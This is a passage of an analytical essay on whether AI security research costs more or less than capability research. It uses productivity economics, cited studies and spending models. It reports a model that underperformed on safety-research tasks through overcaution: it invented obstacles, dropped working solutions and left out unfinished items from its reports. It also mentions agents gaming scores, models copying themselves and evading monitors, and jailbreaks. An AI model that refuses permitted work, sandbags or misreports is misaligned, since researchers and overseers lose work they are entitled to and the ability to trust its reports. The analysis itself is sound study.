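| New drugs, number approved | 1970–2014 | Up 9-fold | Down 5-fold |
| Breast cancer, years of life saved | 1975–2006 | Up 16-fold | Down 23-fold |

(For breast cancer, research effort is the number of published clinical trials.)

Results per unit of effort fell in every row but one. The size of the fall depends heavily on which research counts, as the two rows for corn show. For chips, the fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold across different ways of counting the industry's R&D, and is about 350-fold for Intel and AMD alone. An analyst studying AI security would have the same difficulty, because including work such as human-feedback training could change the trend as well as the total.

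Research productivity can fall faster in one field than in others because the field is expanding quickly, even if it is not running out of ideas faster. Research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year in chips and by about 5 per cent in the whole US economy. But chips improved so quickly that each 1 per cent of improvement lowered research productivity by only about 0.2 per cent, compared with more than 3 per cent for the economy. Bloom and colleagues conclude that chip research had the weakest diminishing returns of any case they could compare. Its productivity fell so fast because companies kept adding researchers. A rapid rise in the cost of AI security results could likewise reflect rapid expansion.

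There are two reasons for caution in applying this method to AI. First, it divides all spending by wages, including spending on equipment. This understates the growth in research inputs when much of the budget goes to computing and computing is getting cheaper. Second, research effort may be a poor guide to results. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found "remarkably weak" statistical evidence that the usual measure of research input affects productivity across the economy.

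Erdil and colleagues also estimated the returns to research in several kinds of software, meaning the long-run growth in performance for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort. They put the return at about 0.8 per cent for computer chess, which had the best data. It could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.9 per cent for programs that solve logic problems, and from 0.2 to 3.1 per cent for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan within set limits). An estimate for AI security would probably be even more uncertain, because the problem is less well defined.

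### Diminishing returns

Results can also become dearer because too many people start work at once. They duplicate one another's experiments, or the newcomers take on less promising questions. Economists often describe this with the formula

results = k × E^λ

where E is research effort, k is a constant, and λ (lambda) is below 1 if extra effort brings diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues use a λ of 1 for their main results and three-quarters as a check. At three-quarters, doubling the effort multiplies results by 2^0.75, or 1.68, so each result takes 19 per cent more effort.

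In the earlier example, security research produced 50 results for $150 million. With input prices constant and λ at three-quarters, doubling the results would require $378 million in total instead of $300 million. The next result would cost about $4 million, although the average so far is $3 million. The average is useful for comparing what the two fields have already produced, but a donor deciding where to give an extra dollar needs the $4 million figure.

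Because of diminishing returns, a smaller field tends to get more results for the same money. For example, if one field spends sixteen times as much as an otherwise similar field but produces only eight times as many results, each of its results costs twice as much. AI security research is the smaller field, which is a reason to expect its results to cost less than capability results, though differences between the problems could easily outweigh this effect.

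Crowding may also be weaker than a λ of three-quarters implies. Bloom and colleagues note that it should matter less when a field grows gradually, and that researchers may become more productive as their numbers grow, because they learn from each other. Research in some fields also gets easier before it gets harder. In cancer research, years of life saved per clinical trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. AI security research is young, so its cost per result might still be falling.

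AI companies could find out more about their own returns. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. A company that asked its security and capability managers these questions would learn which teams expect to gain most from a larger budget, although managers have a reason to exaggerate.

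### Results have no common unit

The main objection to comparing cost per result is that results in the two fields can't be counted in the same unit. A capability result might be a design that cuts the cost of training a model by a tenth. A security result might be a monitor that catches half of an AI agent's attempts at sabotage. Nobody knows how many security results are worth one capability result, so comparing 50 of the first with 100 of the second may be meaningless.

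The objection is correct about such counts. Suppose the security researchers in the first example publish each of their 50 findings as three shorter papers. They now have 150 results at $1 million each, and security appears to have produced more results than capability, although nobody has done any more research. The spending ratio S/C is still 1.5, but the cost ratio s/c has fallen from 3 to 1. A claim that security results cost three times as much as capability results therefore depends on what someone counted as one result.

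Comparing spending totals runs into the same problem. Anyone who infers from budgets of $150 million and $100 million that security research is achieving more has assumed that a dollar buys as much progress in one field as in the other, and that assumption also requires the missing common unit of progress. The objection rules out measuring which field is ahead, but it doesn't undermine the central argument, which is only that spending totals can't answer that question.

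Comparisons over time within one field are valid as long as the unit of output stays the same. If security researchers always publish three papers for each finding, the number of papers is three times the number of findings, but both grow at the same rate. An analyst can therefore say that the cost of a security result rose by 20 per cent while the cost of a capability result fell by 10 per cent without knowing how the two kinds of result compare, but would need to know that to say which field produced more. Analysts can compare input prices directly across fields because pay and computing have the same units in both.

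Even within a field, the measured growth rate depends on the scale. Bloom and colleagues treat each doubling of transistor density as the same amount of progress. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 raised density about three-million-fold. Counting the transistors added each year, instead of the percentage increase, would turn their 18-fold fall in research productivity over that period into a rise of about 165,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the study, asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, calling their definition of an idea convenient and saying that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

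A fixed task gives a firmer measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a standard measure of prediction error had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about nine and a half halvings in seven years. Dividing research spending over those years by the number of halvings would give a cost per halving, which an analyst could track over time. The 700-fold fall is a result of the research rather than a fall in its cost, and the cost of each halving may have been rising throughout.

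Security researchers could also use fixed tasks, for example by recording what it costs to halve the share of a standard set of attacks that get past a model's safeguards. The measure would stay accurate only while those attacks resembled the ones real attackers use. Attackers change their methods, so researchers would need to replace the set regularly, which they don't need to do with a fixed target like GPT-2's score. Results from before and after each replacement wouldn't be comparable unless researchers tested the same safeguards on both the old and new attacks for a while.

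Occasionally one measure reflects both kinds of research. If a new model gets past a company's monitor in 20 per cent of trials and the previous model did so in 10 per cent, capability has advanced faster than security in that task, however many papers either team has published. Such a measure makes it unnecessary to decide how many security results equal one capability result, but it covers only the threat that the trials represent.

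## What makes security research cheaper or more expensive than capability research

### Proving that something does not happen

A team that has made a model better at chemistry can show it with a chemistry test. A team that says it has stopped a model from sabotaging its operators has to show that something doesn't happen, which usually takes many more trials. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of tasks, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, the team needs about

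n = 3 / p

tasks in which nothing goes wrong. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials.

Long tasks make it expensive to show that a model rarely misbehaves. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 per run. The AI Security Institute built the network to test how well models can hack. Twelve runs at that price cost about $2,000, and a single success would have proved that the model could break in. Showing that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a thousand tasks of that length would take about 3,000 runs, which would cost about $504,000.

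Even 3,000 trials without a failure prove little if the model behaves differently outside the test. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Some capability claims are just as hard to check. A bank that wants to confirm that an AI system misreads fewer than one invoice in a thousand also needs 3,000 trials without an error. Some security claims are easy to check, because getting past a safeguard once proves that it has a weakness. The extra cost comes from seeking assurance that no serious weakness is left.

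Security tests can also become obsolete quickly. The institute spent five months building its network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved every run it finished. Evaluators who want to know the limits of a model's hacking ability now need to build a new test. Capability teams also have to replace benchmarks that models have solved, but for them a solved benchmark is a success.

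### Failures that a test can score

Security research can be very cheap where good tests exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the scores and tried again.

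On each test, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five of these scores. A method that did well on two tests but failed to improve a third got zero overall, so the agents could not succeed by fixing only the easiest version of a failure. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and kept one safety test hidden from the agents. The top method improved the hidden score for all ten failures. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

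For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were unequal. The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and was probably due in part to luck.

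The researchers received $150 an hour, so an idea that took eight hours cost $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, or $225 at $3 an hour. The agents' search therefore cost about $1,185, close to the cost of one idea from one person. This total leaves out the computing used for scoring and the work of choosing and validating the tests, which the agents needed to guide their search.

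The agents also needed supervision. Of their 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result. Catching them cost little because other copies of Claude did most of the checking.

All ten failures were already well known and had public tests. Chen and colleagues point out that a new failure has no test, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. An agent that can try 150 ideas at half an hour each could try very few if each trial took a week.

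### Research that experts have to judge

Much security research has no score that researchers can try to improve, such as work on what future models will do or whether a model believes what it tells people. Researchers then have to rely on judgement, starting with which projects to pursue. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models make that choice.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence in both scores.

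Other researchers preferred the same proposal an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, and the weakest about 41 per cent. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so only Fable 5 did even slightly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents, so strong performance on other tasks evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about safety research.

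The disagreement among the human experts may matter more for costs. Before they talked, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues found that after discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent where the experts felt strongly confident, but was no better than chance where they felt less sure.

Getting even this much agreement took 90 hours of researchers' time for the whole set. Each researcher spent 90 minutes rating the proposals for five questions and another 60 minutes discussing them. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, the 90 hours come to $13,500, or about $147 for each pair in the final test.

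Choosing the wrong projects makes each success much more expensive. Suppose a funder repeatedly picks between two projects that cost $1 million each, only one of which would succeed. A funder who picks correctly 77 per cent of the time pays an average of $1.3 million per success, one who is right 60 per cent of the time pays $1.67 million, and one who tosses a coin pays $2 million. These figures assume the experts' preferences are correct, but nobody has carried out the projects to check.

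Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned the comparison between researchers and models in *TASTE* because only the researchers could talk to each other. The researchers did no better than chance until they had talked. One of the test's creators agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion.

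Fable 5's score also depends on the kind of pair. It chose correctly in 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. In those 18, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. This tendency may be easier to correct than poor judgement in general.

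It is also unclear whether security proposals are harder to judge than capability proposals. The creator who replied on LessWrong said that capability research also has many tasks that are hard to verify. Models also struggle with research ideas more generally. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four research areas with papers later published by people in those areas. In blinded reviews, experts thought the AI proposals were weakest in their chances of success. To settle the question, the same judges would need to rate both security and capability proposals.

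### If AI automates capability research first

AI could make both kinds of research cheaper and still leave security further behind. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work on a typical result, at a fraction r of what people charge. If pay is the only cost and an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person, then

new cost / old cost = (1 − f) + f × r

Chen and colleagues' hourly rates of $4 for AI and $150 for people give a ratio, r, of about 0.027. If AI can do 80 per cent of capability work but only 40 per cent of security work, a capability result costs 22 per cent of what it did before and a security result costs 61 per cent. The cost of a security result relative to a capability result therefore rises to 2.8 times its old level. Cheaper AI would not reduce the cost of security much further, because the work still done by people accounts for 60 per cent of the old cost.

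The two shares are invented, but there are reasons to expect a gap between them. Baig and colleagues observe that most efforts to automate research concentrate on subjects with clear scores, such as mathematics and software engineering. Chen and colleagues, although their own agents succeeded, worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. The gap could also open soon. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz quotes a revised version of Anthropic's share prospectus in which the company said it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

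The strongest evidence against the argument is that AI has already automated some security research. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to create training data that would reduce all ten failures at once. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures. Still, a weaker model did much of the work of making a stronger one safer, and security teams would need this kind of help if capability research sped up.

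In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith thinks people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on the alignment problem, but he also examines how the attempt could fail. Chen and colleagues, drawing on work by Bowkis and others, describe the danger that people may not notice an automated researcher's mistakes on problems they cannot judge well. They would then have to pay experts to check everything or accept results that may be wrong. Checking everything would keep f low for the hardest security problems, however capable the agents became.

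### Scale and access

Security projects may also need more money or access than a typical grant provides. O'Brien and colleagues asked their 53 experts to rate research areas from 1 to 5 on two statements: that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues singled out eight areas as highly important but not tractable on that budget. The table lists six of them, followed by two areas the experts considered both important and tractable.

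| Research area | Importance | Progress from $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Protecting the supply chain for AI software and hardware | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Isolated and confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Understanding how models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 |
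| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 |

"Not tractable" is a little strong. A score of 3 is neutral, and only access control scores below that in this table. The survey also lists understanding how models reason among its 15 most promising areas. Only a few people rated each area in the survey.

The low scores for access control, supply chains and weights are still believable, because much of that work has to happen inside AI companies' own systems. An outside group with $10 million can't rebuild a company's data centre to test a safer design. The company wouldn't have to buy access, and it already has a commercial reason to keep its weights from competitors, so the same project might cost it much less. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, multi-year programmes for these areas, and subsidised access to leading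 models for outside researchers.

The survey covered only reliability and security, so it does not show that capability research gets further on small budgets. At Anthropic's average rate of spending in the first half of 2026, $10 million would have paid for about seven hours of the company's computing for training, research and internal use. Many capability projects must also be intractable on that budget.

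All but one of the experts rated at least one area of security research 4 or higher on both statements. They may have been too hopeful about their own subjects, since O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had published in the listed areas, and only about a tenth of the 515 people invited took part.

### Whether more money buys more research

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can take in before the money mostly raises pay or goes to weaker projects. Expected growth in funding is testing that limit in AI security research. The charitable funders on Manifund's list expected to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while the fastest estimate of growth in technical safety staff is 26 per cent a year. If research funding rose that much and staff grew by only 26 per cent, spending per researcher would rise about 2.6-fold.

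Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 1* lists a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Resolution. At $150 an hour, that would pay for about 590 researcher-years, nearly a year's work from all 620 full-time technical researchers that the September 2025 headcount found in the field. Resolution may spread the money over several years or spend much of it on computing, but it can't hire 590 experienced people at once without taking most of the researchers from other organisations.

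Goolsbee's finding about government research money makes it likely that some of the increase will go into salaries, though nobody knows how much. Higher pay may still help. Among the 31 experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. Better salaries could bring people over from capability research, giving security more researchers at a higher cost each, but if AI companies match every offer, only the cost will rise.

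The experts surveyed were optimistic about $10 million grants, but that doesn't settle whether the field can use far larger sums. An expert who thinks $10 million would help an area may doubt that $100 million would help it ten times as much. Giving each of the 15 most promising areas an extra $10 million over two years would cost $75 million a year, about 4 per cent of what the charities on Manifund's list expected to give in 2026.

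Funders with more to spend will also approve some proposals they would once have rejected. They may find it hard to tell how much quality has fallen, because the experts in Baig and colleagues' study agreed so little at first. Real funders probably have an easier task, since human applicants differ in their track records, while the proposals in that study were all written by one model and may have been unusually alike.

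AI agents could raise the field's capacity considerably. A million dollars buys about 6,700 hours of work at $150 an hour but 250,000 hours at $4. Research on failures with good tests can therefore use much more money without many more people, but research that depends on expert judgement can't. A rush of agent-written results could also make the experts who check them even scarcer and better paid.

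### Tools that capability research provides

Security researchers get many of their tools from capability research without paying the full cost of developing them, a benefit economists call a spillover. The small models that Chen and colleagues' agents trained, such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, are free to download, although their developers spent a lot of money making them. The agents ran on a commercial model that cost a few dollars an hour because other customers were helping to pay for its development.

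Small models help keep the cost of security research down. Half an hour on one chip costs $1.50 at $3 an hour, and about three-quarters of the agents' methods built their training data partly from the small model's own answers, which saved paying people to write examples. Capability researchers also try out ideas on small models, so this makes security research cheaper than capability research only if security researchers need large models less often. Safety's small share of Anthropic's research computing doesn't prove that they do, since safety teams may want more computing than they get.

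Some problems don't show up in small models. Chen and colleagues warn that a failure may seem too minor to test in a weak model, yet become dangerous in a stronger one. Progress in capability therefore gives security researchers better tools but also more work to do.

Spillovers also mean that the right cost to use depends on the decision being made. A charity deciding where to give can leave out the cost of developing free models, because its grant won't affect whether companies make them. A government considering a limit on capability research should be more careful, since a limit might slow the supply of tools that keep security research cheap. New failures would also appear more slowly, and nobody has estimated which effect would be larger.

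### The closest thing to a direct measurement

Comparing the two costs directly requires tasks that differ only in whether they serve security or capability. OpenAI created some in 2026 while investigating a fault in GPT-6 Astra. Its researchers had noticed that when they used the model for safety research, it invented obstacles and abandoned working solutions. One project stalled for days, then moved quickly once the researchers switched to another model.

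IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes a test in which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the same code but changed the names, comments and documentation so that a task looked like either safety research or capability research. OpenAI scored the work against a hidden checklist. According to OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items when the task looked like safety research and about 16 per cent when it looked like capability research. If both versions cost the same to run, each completed item cost 1.6 times as much when the task looked like safety research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap.

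Excessive caution is the likely cause of the gap. Safety researchers often ask a model to write an attack or to train another model to evade a monitor, and these requests resemble the misuse that developers train models to refuse. The gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 0.75 when OpenAI left out every run in which Astra's written reasoning expressed any ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was deliberately obstructing safety research, though it couldn't exclude motives that the model never wrote down. If caution is the cause, better training could remove most of this extra cost. For now, researchers also lose time finding out what Astra left undone, because it did not always report this.

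The ratio of 1.6 applies to one model doing coding tasks. Nobody has measured the ratio for complete projects, including salaries, computing and failed attempts, or for the two fields as a whole. Nobody knows whether security research overall is cheaper or more expensive than capability research. Within security research, the evidence indicates that reducing a known failure that a test can score has become cheap, while ruling out rare or hidden failures and securing a company's own systems remain expensive.

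The average cost of a security result therefore depends heavily on the mix of cheap and expensive problems. Suppose reducing a known failure costs a fifth as much as a capability result, and ruling out a hidden failure costs ten times as much as a capability result. If 95 per cent of security results reduce known failures, the average security result costs about 0.7 times as much as a capability result. If 80 per cent do, it costs about 2.2 times as much. A company could lower its average by neglecting the expensive problems.

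## Whether more research results mean security is keeping pace

Security research could produce more results than capability research and still leave people less protected every year. Security keeps pace when its results are ready by the time the capabilities that require them arrive, and a count of results doesn't show when each one was ready. The results also don't protect anyone until developers use them.

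### Results, timing and adoption

Suppose security research doubles its yearly output in two years, while capability research increases its output by only half. Suppose also that as models become more capable, each capability result creates more security problems than the last, and that developers use four-fifths of the solutions.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results | 40 | 50 | 60 |
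| Security problems they create | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Security problems solved | 50 | 70 | 100 |
| Running total of unsolved problems | 0 | 30 | 130 |
| Running total of solutions nobody uses | 10 | 24 | 44 |
| **Share of all problems with a solution in use** | **80%** | **64%** | **50%** |

Security research produces more results than capability research every year, yet by the third year half of the problems have no solution in use. More research could solve the 130 unsolved problems, but it would not put the 44 unused solutions into use. Only developers can do that, either by choice or because the law requires it.

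Nobody has counted real security problems this way, but new abilities do create them. A model that can't copy itself onto another computer needs no safeguard against doing so. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this ability, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts models' success rate at 5 per cent in 2023 and 60 per cent in 2025. AISI had no evidence of a model trying it unprompted. Elsewhere, AISI writes that the gap between capabilities and the measures against their risks "is growing fast", but it gives no measurement.

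By the time a slow security project is finished, the problem it addresses may have grown. AISI's trends report estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles roughly every eight months, and AISI later put the doubling time at 4.7 months. If a defence takes 16 months to develop and install, models would by then be able to complete tasks four times as long at the slower rate, and more than ten times as long at the faster one.

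Open-weight models create another deadline for defenders. According to outside data cited by AISI, these models are four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. A company can limit misuse of a new ability by monitoring its customers, but monitoring helps much less once anyone can download a model with the same ability. Defenders therefore have perhaps four to eight months to prepare in ways that don't depend on the company, such as fixing vulnerable software.

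Companies can also keep pace by holding capabilities back. Anthropic says in its share prospectus, which Gan cites, that it has delayed releases and limited early access to models so that safety measures keep pace. This costs it sales but requires no extra research. It also does little about harm from models the company already uses internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers misaligned models more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the company's own use than through customers' use. For that danger, the relevant date is therefore when staff start using a model, which may be well before its release.

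Adoption is uneven too. AISI found that the strength of safeguards varies between models. Some developers may not have bothered with methods that others use, or may not know about them. If a company invents a good defence and keeps it secret, only that company's systems benefit from the result.

### A single weak point, or a single solution

Imagine that attackers have five ways to misuse a model. The developer's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attacks by four of the routes and 40 per cent by the fifth. The average is 87 per cent, but an attacker who knows the routes will choose the fifth. When attackers can choose,

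protection = the lowest of the success rates of the safeguards

or 40 per cent here. Ten new results that raised the other four rates to 99.9 per cent would change nothing. One result that raised the fifth to 80 per cent would cut successful attacks by two-thirds. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, and the total number of results says very little about it.

Publishing a model's weights creates a weak link of this kind. Users can run the model outside the company's monitoring and, as the AI Security Institute points out, retrain it to stop refusing requests. A hundred excellent papers on monitoring would not protect people from such a model. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, except that fewer people have the copy. O'Brien and colleagues' experts considered protecting weights important but hard to advance with $10 million. The weakest remaining point is likely to be expensive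 to fix, since researchers tend to solve cheap problems first.

Accidents are different, because random faults aren't aimed at the weakest safeguard. If a model makes five kinds of dangerous mistake equally often, eliminating any one of them removes a fifth of the accidents, so more results do mean more protection. A misaligned model that makes occasional bad decisions resembles a faulty machine, but one that is trying to evade its operators will look for gaps as an attacker would.

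Defences can also work in layers. If an attack has to get past two monitors that each stop 90 per cent of attempts, and their failures are independent, 1 per cent of attempts succeed. But two monitors built on the same model probably miss some of the same attacks, so the second may add much less protection.

At the other extreme, one cheap general solution, such as a reliable way to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, could make most other results unnecessary. A field that found it would have achieved more with that one result than another field with five hundred. A low or falling count could then be good news. Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which one set of training data reduced ten failures at once, is a small step in this direction.

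Even a single solution may fail if one part of it does. The AI Security Institute thinks that alignment methods must solve three problems in combination: rewarding the right behaviour where people cannot judge it efficiently, ruling out hidden errors that work together against human intentions, and getting an AI assistant to do its best when it helps people supervise other systems. Solving two of the three would look like good progress if results were counted, but it might provide little protection. If every company adopted the same general solution, a flaw in it would also expose all of them.

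### How much to spend

Economists have tried to calculate how much society should spend on reducing AI risk, and the answer depends on what the money can achieve. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a single danger, that AI kills everyone in about ten years. People in the model care only about their own lives and can give up consumption to reduce the danger. In slightly simplified notation,

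remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^n]

where δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the part of it that spending could remove, ξ is the fraction of that part that a full year's GDP would remove, and n is total spending in years of GDP. Jones starts with a risk of 1 per cent, half of it removable, and a ξ of one half, so that each year's GDP halves the removable part. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption.

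With these numbers, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of the simulations it is zero, because the risk is very small or spending does too little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, reports the conclusion that spending should be at least 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

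These figures look much too high for a 1 per cent risk, because the calculation appears to count ten years of benefits from the spending but only one year of its cost. At $56,000 of consumption per person, giving up 15.8 per cent for ten years costs each person about $88,000. Jones values the average life remaining when the danger arrives at about $7.5 million, so lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $25,000. Counting the full cost has the same effect in the formula as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's answer for a 1 per cent risk is the right answer for a 10 per cent risk.

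| Removable risk that a year's GDP removes (ξ) | Jones's result for a 1% risk | Full cost, 1% risk | Full cost, 5% risk | Full cost, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP | 0 | 0 | 7.2% |
| 50% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| 80% | 12.5% of GDP | 0 | 8.8% | 12.5% |

With the full cost included and Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending anything is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent. This weakens the claim, also made in the published chapter's abstract, that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most of the cases considered. Large spending could still be justified. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. People who accept those estimates should still support very large budgets if they think the research works well enough.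 Valuing future generations would also raise the justified amount.

The best level of spending therefore depends heavily on how well the research works. At a 5 per cent risk, raising ξ from 20 to 50 per cent raises the best level from nothing to 8.3 per cent of GDP. But better research doesn't always justify more spending. At a 10 per cent risk, raising ξ from 50 to 80 per cent lowers the best share from 15.8 to 12.5 per cent, because less spending is enough to remove most of the danger. Nobody has measured ξ for AI, and Jones's simulations use random values between 0 and 0.99.

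Showing that people would pay a lot for safety doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't show whether more research would provide that safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that society would give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on a very low estimate of that risk. They compare a future with risky AI to one in which the spending makes a good outcome certain. They conclude that underinvestment in safety research is "colossal", but that follows only if research can provide a good part of this certainty.

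### How to divide computing power

Gan starts from computing power instead of GDP. The model follows one AI company from the point when AI can take over coding until it outperforms top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. During that time people could permanently lose control of AI. At any moment,

hazard = (danger from current capability + danger from the speed of progress) × e^(−S)

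where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding the hazard over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets it at 75 per cent at full speed, a judgement borrowed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not an estimate from data.

A regulator then moves computing power from customers to safety research. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Capability research keeps its half of the computing power throughout, so every new capability still arrives on schedule.

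| Policy | Safety research's share of computing | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant larger share | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Larger share early on | More than a third at first, falling to 5% halfway to the final capability | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount under the second and third policies, so the fall from 58 to 51 per cent comes entirely from timing. Knowledge gained early can reduce more of the hazard, and customers lose least from giving up computing power at the start, when the company has less of it and its models are weaker. If the probability at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the early policy lowers it to 14 per cent, and in both cases the policy cuts H by about half.

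These results depend on safety research being very productive. Gan chose the rate at which knowledge grows so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, another judgement from the AI Futures Project's example. That rate implies that ordinary safety research, with 5 per cent of the computing power, halves all later hazard every eight months. Extra computing power helps less than proportionally:

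speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

Half of the learning, such as what the company learns from models already in use, needs no dedicated computing power. Nearly tripling the share to 14.8 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only 36 per cent.

The productivity of safety research also determines whether slowing capability research helps. At Gan's baseline, moving a little computing power to safety from capability research reduces hazard by 25 per cent more than moving it from customers, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new capability arrives. But a slower company spends longer at each dangerous level. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, the longer exposure would outweigh the extra learning, and taking the computing power from customers would reduce hazard more.

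Gan's baseline is also optimistic because safety knowledge never goes out of date and the danger ends after the final capability arrives. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant rule with the same budget leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 per cent. In the baseline, safety knowledge also reduces every kind of hazard by the same proportion, which rules out weak links. Suppose instead that half of the hazard at full speed comes from misaligned models and half from stolen ones, and that research eliminates the first half completely. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 50 per cent, and further alignment research cannot lower it.

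The two models make very different assumptions about what research can achieve. In Jones's model, halving the removable risk takes a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion. In Gan's, ordinary safety research does something similar in eight months. Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 5 per cent of that for eight months would be about $1.3 billion. The comparison is rough because it leaves out salaries and Gan's model covers only one company, but these limits can't explain a gap of more than ten-thousandfold. Neither model provides evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. Gan suggests measuring how quickly particular safety work reduces the assessed hazard, which can't be learned from publication counts.

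### Measuring protection directly

An analyst could measure outcomes rather than research results, for example how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards or how often models misbehave. This avoids having to compare cost per result between fields, which is hard because their results have no common unit.

AISI had experts try to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, the newer model's safeguards took 40 times as much effort to get past. This is better evidence of progress than a count of safeguard papers, because it comes from attempts to break the safeguards.

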